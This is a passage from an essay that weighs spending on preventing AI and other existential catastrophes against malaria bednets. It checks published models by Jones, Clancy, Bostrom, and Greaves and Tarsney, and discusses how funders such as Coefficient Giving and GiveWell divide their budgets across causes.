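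In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. Across ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is low or money does little to reduce it.

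The 15.8% figure doesn't fit his own inputs. Spending that share of income for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of income, and in his model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He values the life people would have left after the decade at roughly 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. People would pay nearly four times what they gain.

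The model seems to count the lost consumption for one year instead of ten. If we count all ten, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit, and the best level of spending in the main case is zero. The model's spending level of 15.8% would be right if the risk were 10%. That is Ord's figure for AI over the next century, and it is far above the risk Jones assumes for the decade.

That zero depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much safety work achieves. In Jones's model, the first $1 billion of American spending removes only about 0.001% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of well-chosen work removes 1% of it, about 800 times as much. The first projects in a neglected field are usually the best, but in Jones's model the first billion does hardly any more good than the hundredth. The corrected result is therefore a reason to doubt that countries should spend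 a large share of GDP on AI risk if that risk is 1%, as Jones assumes, but it has little bearing on budgets of a few billion dollars.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Some ways of preventing catastrophe would themselves lead to deaths, because they delay progress that would save people. Clancy compares the benefits of faster science with the danger that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. He estimates that an extra year of science raises everyone's later income by 0.25% and lengthens their lives. It also lets small groups make such weapons a year sooner.

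In his preferred model, the number of births is the same whether or not science speeds up, so the harm comes from people dying early, not from people never existing. If the weapons can't end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile unless they kill more than about 0.13% of people each year, which is over ten million people in today's population. The superforecasters' tournament forecasts imply about 170,000 deaths a year and the experts' imply about three million, so both favour faster science.

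The possibility of extinction can reverse the answer. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of the world's present welfare and finds how valuable it must be before slowing science is better:

| Forecasts | Annual extinction risk from engineered viruses | Slowing science is better if the future is worth more than | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 years | Below 0.05% a year |
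| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 years | Below 1.4% a year |

The last column shows the highest rate at which someone can discount later welfare for the future still to be worth that much, if income keeps growing by 1% a year. In 2023 the American government recommended a rate of 1.1% for the longest periods, in guidance it has since withdrawn. At that rate, slowing science is better under the experts' forecasts but not under the superforecasters'.

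Eight billion people with 40 years left have about 40 years of the world's present welfare ahead of them, which is below both thresholds. But Clancy also counts the benefits of science to people who aren't born yet. Excluding those benefits would lower the thresholds, so his figures don't show what would be best for people alive now.

He gives the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right. One reason is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Another is that the people most worried about AI also gave much higher estimates of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. He also allows for the chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, or that faster science would bring protection sooner. With these included, he estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't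 worth the extinction risk.

Clancy doesn't do this calculation, because he distrusts models so far from experience. But a 6% chance that the experts' risk estimate is right, with no extinction risk if it is wrong, would put the threshold at roughly 2,000 years. Anyone who expects civilisation to last much longer than that, and values that future accordingly, should still worry. He recommends pursuing faster science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, which seems sensible where policies can do one without hindering the other.

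### Superintelligence and the people who die while waiting

Bostrom returns to the conflict between speed and safety in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares building such AI to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition.

People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone. Launching increases average life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

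**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A launch can usually be delayed rather than abandoned, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay in his model is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the deaths during the extra wait would outweigh the gain.

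His model probably exaggerates those deaths. It gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which means 200 million deaths in the first year. The true number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Putting the true rate into his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to 11 years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate rises as today's population ages, but still far longer than eight months.

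Valuing later years less can also lengthen the optimal wait before launch. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, it is best to launch immediately when all years count equally. With a 3% annual discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, and says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

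His argument counts against long delays, but it makes safety research more valuable. If success brings 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk at launch by one percentage point gives each person an expected 14 extra years, compared with 0.4 years if success doesn't extend lifespans. This doesn't necessarily favour prevention over malaria medicine, because a child saved from malaria today might also live to receive the life-extending treatment.

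Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that AI could bring something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. In the same discussion, Bostrom tells critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

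The future can also count through the wishes of people alive now. Someone who believes that unborn people lose nothing by never existing can still accept that people today care whether humanity continues. Shulman and Thornley think governments should count what citizens would pay to help it continue. If each American paid $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley say is enough to build extensive refuges. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50% did so when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

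### How likely and how preventable the catastrophe must be

If catastrophe is likely within decades, it can seem obvious that nobody needs future generations to justify preventing it. For a rich government protecting its own citizens, that is true even at fairly low probabilities. A donor who could buy bednets instead also needs the money to remove enough of the risk:

| Chance that the catastrophe kills everyone | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match bednets |
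|---|---|
| 0.01% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 0.023% |

If $1 billion removes 1% of AI risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, prevention saves more lives per dollar than bednets whenever that risk is above 0.23%. Their deliberately low estimate of 0.1% is below this threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above it, and at Ord's 10%, prevention saves a life for $125. If the field has grown so much that $1 billion now removes only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 2.3%.

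Even when a catastrophe is likely, preventing it can save fewer lives per dollar than bednets do. Their pandemic programme costs $250 billion and removes 1% of the extinction risk. Counting just the lives saved by preventing extinction, it would match bednets only if the chance of extinction were about 57%.

These thresholds assume the catastrophe happens tomorrow. Most forecasts run to 2100, by which time nearly everyone alive today will have died of something else. Suppose that today's population dies off steadily over 80 years and that a catastrophe is equally likely in any year until 2100. People now alive would then lose about 14 years each on average, rather than 40. If a child saved by a bednet gains 60 years, the shares in the table must be about four times as large.

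With that correction, and if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI work beats bednets when the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above about 1%. The tournament experts' estimate of 3% is above this threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. Under the usual person-affecting view, people who will be born anyway also count. Including them brings the threshold back down, because a catastrophe in 2090 would kill billions of them.

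A danger that comes sooner threatens more of the people alive now. If Christiano is right that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening in the coming year, and if it would kill everyone, $1 billion would match bednets by removing only about 1/3,000 of the risk, even if benefits are measured in years of life saved. But research funded today would have little time to affect a takeover that close, so the money might not remove even that much.

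## Dividing money between the two kinds of problem

A foundation with $1 billion can divide its money between fighting malaria and preventing catastrophes. It has enough to fund the best projects of one kind until only weaker ones are left, and then switch to the other.

### When expected value favours a split

Someone who maximises expected value splits a budget only if returns diminish. The most promising prevention projects get funded first, so later dollars go to less promising ones. This person should fund prevention until the next dollar would save as many lives, on average, if spent on bednets instead.

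Suppose bednets save a life for $4,000, however many the foundation buys, and spending x on prevention lowers the chance of extinction by

**10^−6 × ln(1 + x ÷ $100 million)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first $100 million lowers the risk by about 0.7 in a million, but the last $100 million of the budget would lower it by only about 0.1 in a million. If N lives depend on survival, the number of lives that the next dollar for prevention saves is

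**N × 10^−6 ÷ ($100 million + x)**

The next dollar for bednets saves 1/4,000 of a life. The two are equal when

**x = ($0.004 × N) − $100 million**

| Lives that depend on survival | Best spending on prevention | Best spending on bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| 100 billion | $300 million | $700 million |
| 100 trillion | $1 billion | Nothing |

If only people alive today count, even the first dollar for prevention is a poor buy, at $12,500 per life saved. With 100 billion lives at stake, the split saves about 314,000 lives in expectation, compared with 250,000 if the foundation spends everything on bednets and 240,000 if everything goes to prevention. With 100 trillion lives at stake, the formula gives nearly $400 billion, which is more than the foundation has. The foundation's last dollar for prevention still saves lives at $11 each.

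The foundation should fund both kinds of problem only if the number of lives at stake is between 25 billion and 275 billion. That range is narrow, given that estimates of the future population differ by factors of a billion or more. Uncertainty about the number doesn't widen the range, because only the average matters. A 1% chance of 100 trillion lives brings the average to at least a trillion, in which case the foundation should spend its whole budget on prevention.

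For a donor with $1 million, the range shrinks to 25–25.25 billion lives. How much other people have already given matters far more. If 100 billion lives are at stake and others have spent $300 million on prevention, the donor should buy bednets. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives the same reason for not publishing one ideal split: a donor might spend the first dollar and the thousandth the same way, but the best funds will have all the money they can use well long before the billionth.

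Returns on near-term programmes diminish too. In 2026 GiveWell expected more money, so it lowered its bar for funding a programme from 8 times its standard reference value to 6 times. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), this may lead to about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made. A dollar spent at the new bar does three quarters as much good as one spent at the old bar, though most programmes GiveWell funds are well above the new bar.

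### How much money the argument covers

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney ask how far the case for prevention would survive a large increase in spending. Minimal longtermism is the view that it is extremely important for philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers to put significantly more resources into a few technological risks, which might take less than 2% of world income. Expansive longtermism is the view that many other kinds of action also greatly improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that both claims would still be true even if more than half of world income already went to such work.

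The usual argument supports only the minimal version, because it multiplies the effect of the next dollar, not the trillionth, by the size of the future. To show how much this difference matters, Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that can spend money only on prevention and present consumption. Both have logarithmic returns, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The world now spends about $1 billion a year on prevention, or 0.001% of its income. Giving everyone $500 a year, which is what people in extreme poverty live on, would take about 4% of world income, or 4,000 times as much.

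Suppose the next dollar for prevention does k times as much good as giving that dollar to someone in extreme poverty. If everyone shares consumption equally, their assumptions imply that the best share of world income for prevention is

**k ÷ (k + 4,000)**

| Prevention's present advantage (k) | Best share of world income | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $250 billion |
| 40 | 1% | $1 trillion |
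| 100 | 2.4% | $2.4 trillion |
| 1,000 | 20% | $20 trillion |
| 10,000 | 71% | $71 trillion |

Even the smallest advantage in the table calls for spending 250 times as much as now. The minimal version holds for advantages up to about 80, while the expansive version, marked by spending half of world income, requires an advantage of 4,000. Greaves and Tarsney say that some longtermists believe the advantage is 10 or less and others 10,000 or more.

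The estimates for a single donation support both ends of the table. On the cautious estimate of the future population, the hypothetical donation does forty times as much good as malaria medicine. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending on AI risk does 4,000 times as much good as spending on bednets. If bednets and cash for the very poor did equal good, the second ratio would justify spending half the world's income on AI risk. With logarithmic returns, that spending would remove only about 11% of the risk, which Greaves and MacAskill put at 0.1%. Under the formula, it is still worthwhile because 100 trillion lives are at stake.

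The case for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive, as Greaves and Tarsney say. It rests partly on a proposed law that scientific knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, the shares in the table are too high.

The argument could also apply to more money if indirect work lowers the risk. Better education might produce voters who demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and better forecasting might give earlier warning of dangerous technology. Outside the work on technological risks, Greaves and Tarsney find settling space especially promising, along with investing money now to spend on the far future later. They think the case for expansive longtermism is much more speculative than the case for the minimal version.

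### Sharing a budget between moral views

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, splits its money for a different reason, its uncertainty about which moral view is right. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a worldview as a set of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. Its four worldviews prioritize global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals.

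The policy goes back to Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Open Philanthropy gave three arguments for it at the time. The first is that returns diminish within each worldview. The second is that a funder with staff in many areas can change direction if its opinions change. The third is that if people with different values didn't know which of them would end up rich, they would agree in advance to share.

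The prevention curve used for the foundation shows why people with different priorities might agree to share money. Suppose ten people each have an equal chance of receiving $1 billion, and one of them cares only about extinction. That person can expect to lower the risk by 0.24 in a million if the recipient keeps all the money. If the recipient splits it equally among the ten, the person who cares only about extinction gets $100 million for certain and lowers the risk by 0.69 in a million.

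The main objection is that such a split gives up a great deal of expected value. Suppose a donor has a 10% credence in the total view and a 90% credence in the person-affecting view, and can use $1 million for malaria medicine or for the invented risk reduction of one in ten billion. The table shows the expected lives saved on each view, and the average weighted by the donor's credences:

| Use of the money | Total view | Person-affecting view | Weighted average |
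|---|---|---|---|
| All to prevention | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1,001 |
| 10% to prevention, 90% to malaria | 1,225 | 225 | 325 |
| All to malaria | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Splitting the money in proportion to credence loses two thirds of the expected value. A credence of 2.5% in the total view is enough to give prevention the higher average. Coefficient Giving concedes that its policy will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It also accepts that a charity has less reason than an investor to diversify, because a funder faces nothing like bankruptcy.

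Its reply is that the average may be meaningless, because worldviews can disagree about what kind of thing matters and so have no common scale. This is persuasive when the choice is between helping chickens and helping children. It is less persuasive here, because both views in the table value the life of a child saved from malaria, so a donor can use that life as the unit. The views differ on whether to count future lives too.

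The reply is also hard to reconcile with how the organisation describes its budgeting. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation tries to make the last dollar do equal good within causes and "sometimes across" them. Making returns equal across two worldviews requires measuring both on a common scale.

Some philosophers defend the proportional split as the result of an imagined negotiation. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, each moral theory has a representative who receives a share of the donor's resources proportional to the donor's credence in that theory, and the representatives then bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it.

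Nash bargaining, a standard method from economics, chooses the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains, after raising each gain to the power of that party's weight. Suppose one representative cares only about prevention and the other only about malaria, and returns don't diminish. If the donor's credence in the first view is p and a share s of the money goes to prevention, the product is proportional to

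**s^p × (1 − s)^(1 − p)**

The product is highest when s equals p, so a view with a 10% credence gets 10% of the money. Multiplying the number of future lives by a billion raises the product by the same proportion for every possible split, so the best split stays the same. Prevention therefore no longer takes the whole budget just because the number of future lives is vast. But good evidence about effectiveness doesn't change the split either. If someone discovered a way to make prevention a million times more effective, prevention would still get 10%.

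### Distrust, learning and option value

A donor who doubts an estimate should shrink it, as Karnofsky's adjustment does. One option will usually still have the higher expected value, so doubt is a reason to split the money only if the donor is also averse to risk.

Even someone who only maximises expected value can have reason to spend on both, because of what they could learn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a kind of prevention does ten times as much good as bednets and a 90% chance that it does none. Without more information, spending $1 billion on either saves an expected 250,000 lives. If a $10 million trial could show whether the prevention works, the foundation could spend the remaining $990 million on the better option and save about 470,000 lives in expectation.

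No trial can settle that question for extinction risk, but funders can use small grants to find out whether a field has capable people and useful projects. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that early money built a profession, but it doesn't measure how much safer people are as a result.

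### Rethink Priorities' tools

Rethink Priorities has built several tools that quantify these disagreements. The Portfolio Builder lets users see how attitudes to risk affect a set of grants, and the Moral Parliament divides a budget between moral theories. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities added the Donor Compass quiz and the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to other funds. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000 (Nenadov Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*).

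Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains how the model behind the fund works:

1. Simulations estimate a range of results for each recipient fund, in units such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering.
2. Each worldview turns those results into a single score, using its own weights for animals, risk and six periods of time, the last of which starts 500 years from now.
3. Six different methods, including Nash bargaining, combine the scores and divide the budget in steps of $2 million. A fund's score falls as it receives money.
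4. The final split is a weighted average of what the six methods recommend.

Work on catastrophic risks scores far above everything else under any worldview that gives meaningful weight to the period more than 500 years away, unless that worldview is averse to risk. In the discussion of the fund's launch, Rethink Priorities gives the example of a very cautious worldview with a 1% weight on that period. Someone who holds it might reject some of this work because a grant that accidentally raised the risk would do permanent harm. Five of the model's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

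Other assumptions matter less than one might expect. The model reduces the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to account for the chance that AI ends the world or makes that work pointless. Rethink Priorities based this figure on informal conversations and its own judgement. Raising it to 90% would increase AI safety funding only slightly, and would lower total spending on catastrophic risks because it also applies to pandemics and nuclear weapons. At launch, about 46% of the money went to animal welfare, partly because its effects are easier to observe.

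The model also assumes a time of perils, in which risk is high now but later falls. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and hopes to add these possibilities to the model. Thorstad's calculations imply that leaving them out favours prevention.

The method the model uses to combine worldviews can affect how it divides the money as much as the worldviews themselves. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, entered one set of beliefs into the Moral Parliament and tried different methods of combining them. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Davis reports that some methods gave at least 75% of the money to global health, others gave that much to animals, and others gave that much to catastrophic risks. Adding a tenth project to the original nine substantially changed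 one method's result. Small amounts of risk aversion tended to favour global health and animals.

Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that any one cause is best. He compares this to a dispute among ten theories about the origin of life, where no decisive experiment is expected and an outsider would be foolish to put more than 50% on any of them. The comparison supports modesty about moral theories, but it gives less support to any particular split of the money, because his own results show that the split depends on which method is used, and nobody knows how to choose one.

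The tools are most useful for identifying which assumption a recommendation depends on. Rethink Priorities has received grants from some of the organisations whose funds it recommends, and it publishes its inputs so that others can check them. A donor who rejects its view of animals or the distant future can change the relevant inputs and see whether the recommendation changes.

### What funders and governments spend

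Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, gives a rough breakdown of its spending and of the wider group of organisations that direct donations according to cost-effectiveness. GiveWell (2026) reports its own total:

| Funder | Total in 2025 | Catastrophic risks | Global health | Animal welfare |
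|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| GiveWell | $427 million | None | 100% | None |
| The whole group | About $2 billion | 30% | 50% | 10% |

These percentages imply that the group spent about $600 million on catastrophic risks, about $500 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Because one organisation supplied most of the money, the group's overall split is weak evidence of what donors in general believe.

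Funding for global health is growing quickly in 2026. In February, GiveWell aimed to make at least $500 million in grants this year, and by July it expected to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, an amount GiveWell said would be a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants. Coefficient Giving then raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion.

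Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge, so it doesn't mean that the organisation has lost faith in prevention. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to bring much more money in the next few years, and it wants to spend some of its own before they fund the best opportunities. Diminishing returns therefore affect when it gives as well as what it gives to.

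Governments have far more money but spend a tiny share of it on existential risk. In *Sobreviviremos los próximos 100 años*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2024) reports that Ord suggested the world should spend 1% of its income on reducing extinction risk. Ord estimated that governments were spending a thousandth of that in 2020, or about 0.001% of world income, which is roughly $1 billion a year. His estimate leaves out anything governments have started since. In Greaves and Tarsney's model, 1% is the best share if prevention now has a fortyfold advantage.

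### Singer's warning

Singer is a utilitarian who founded a charity to fight extreme poverty. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warns that concern about extinction can shrink current problems "to almost nothing" and can justify almost anything that helps humanity survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future, such as getting them out of poverty and into school.

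The expected-value formula makes present problems count for little next to preventing a catastrophe. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, the foundation's $1 billion saves an expected 240 million lives when spent on prevention. The same money would save 250,000 people if spent on bednets, about a thousandth as many, so the foundation buys no bednets.

One longtermist answer is that critics overlook the conditions attached to such conclusions. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that when Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, he was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians", and he isn't one. This is a fair defence of Bostrom, but it doesn't help people who accept the utilitarian premises.

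Greaves and Tarsney give a better answer by separating what would be best from what people have a duty to do. Many people believe that giving 99% of their income to the poor would do the most good, but deny that they must do it, without concluding that poverty is unimportant. Similarly, someone can think that enormous spending on prevention would be best but accept a duty to make only part of that sacrifice. Rules against harming people can also still apply, which addresses Singer's fear that survival would justify almost anything.

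They also describe two futures in which society gives priority to preventing catastrophe. In the first, most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, while a few others grow just enough rice and beans to feed them, and there is little money for healthcare or the arts. In the second, society soon runs out of the most targeted projects, and the best remaining ways to lower the risk are good government, education and prosperity, which people would want anyway. They find the first future somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel long before reaching it.

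The second future is close to what Singer recommends, but the targeted work comes first. That order seems right, since another school seems very unlikely to lower the risk of an engineered pandemic as much as the best research on preventing one. Singer himself says it would be hard to argue that Ord's 1% is too much.

Spending 1% of the world's income on preventing catastrophes would leave 99% for everything else, so nobody would have to neglect malaria to pay for it. But a single foundation that maximises expected value and accepts the estimate of 100 trillion lives should still spend nothing on bednets until other funders have paid for the best prevention projects.
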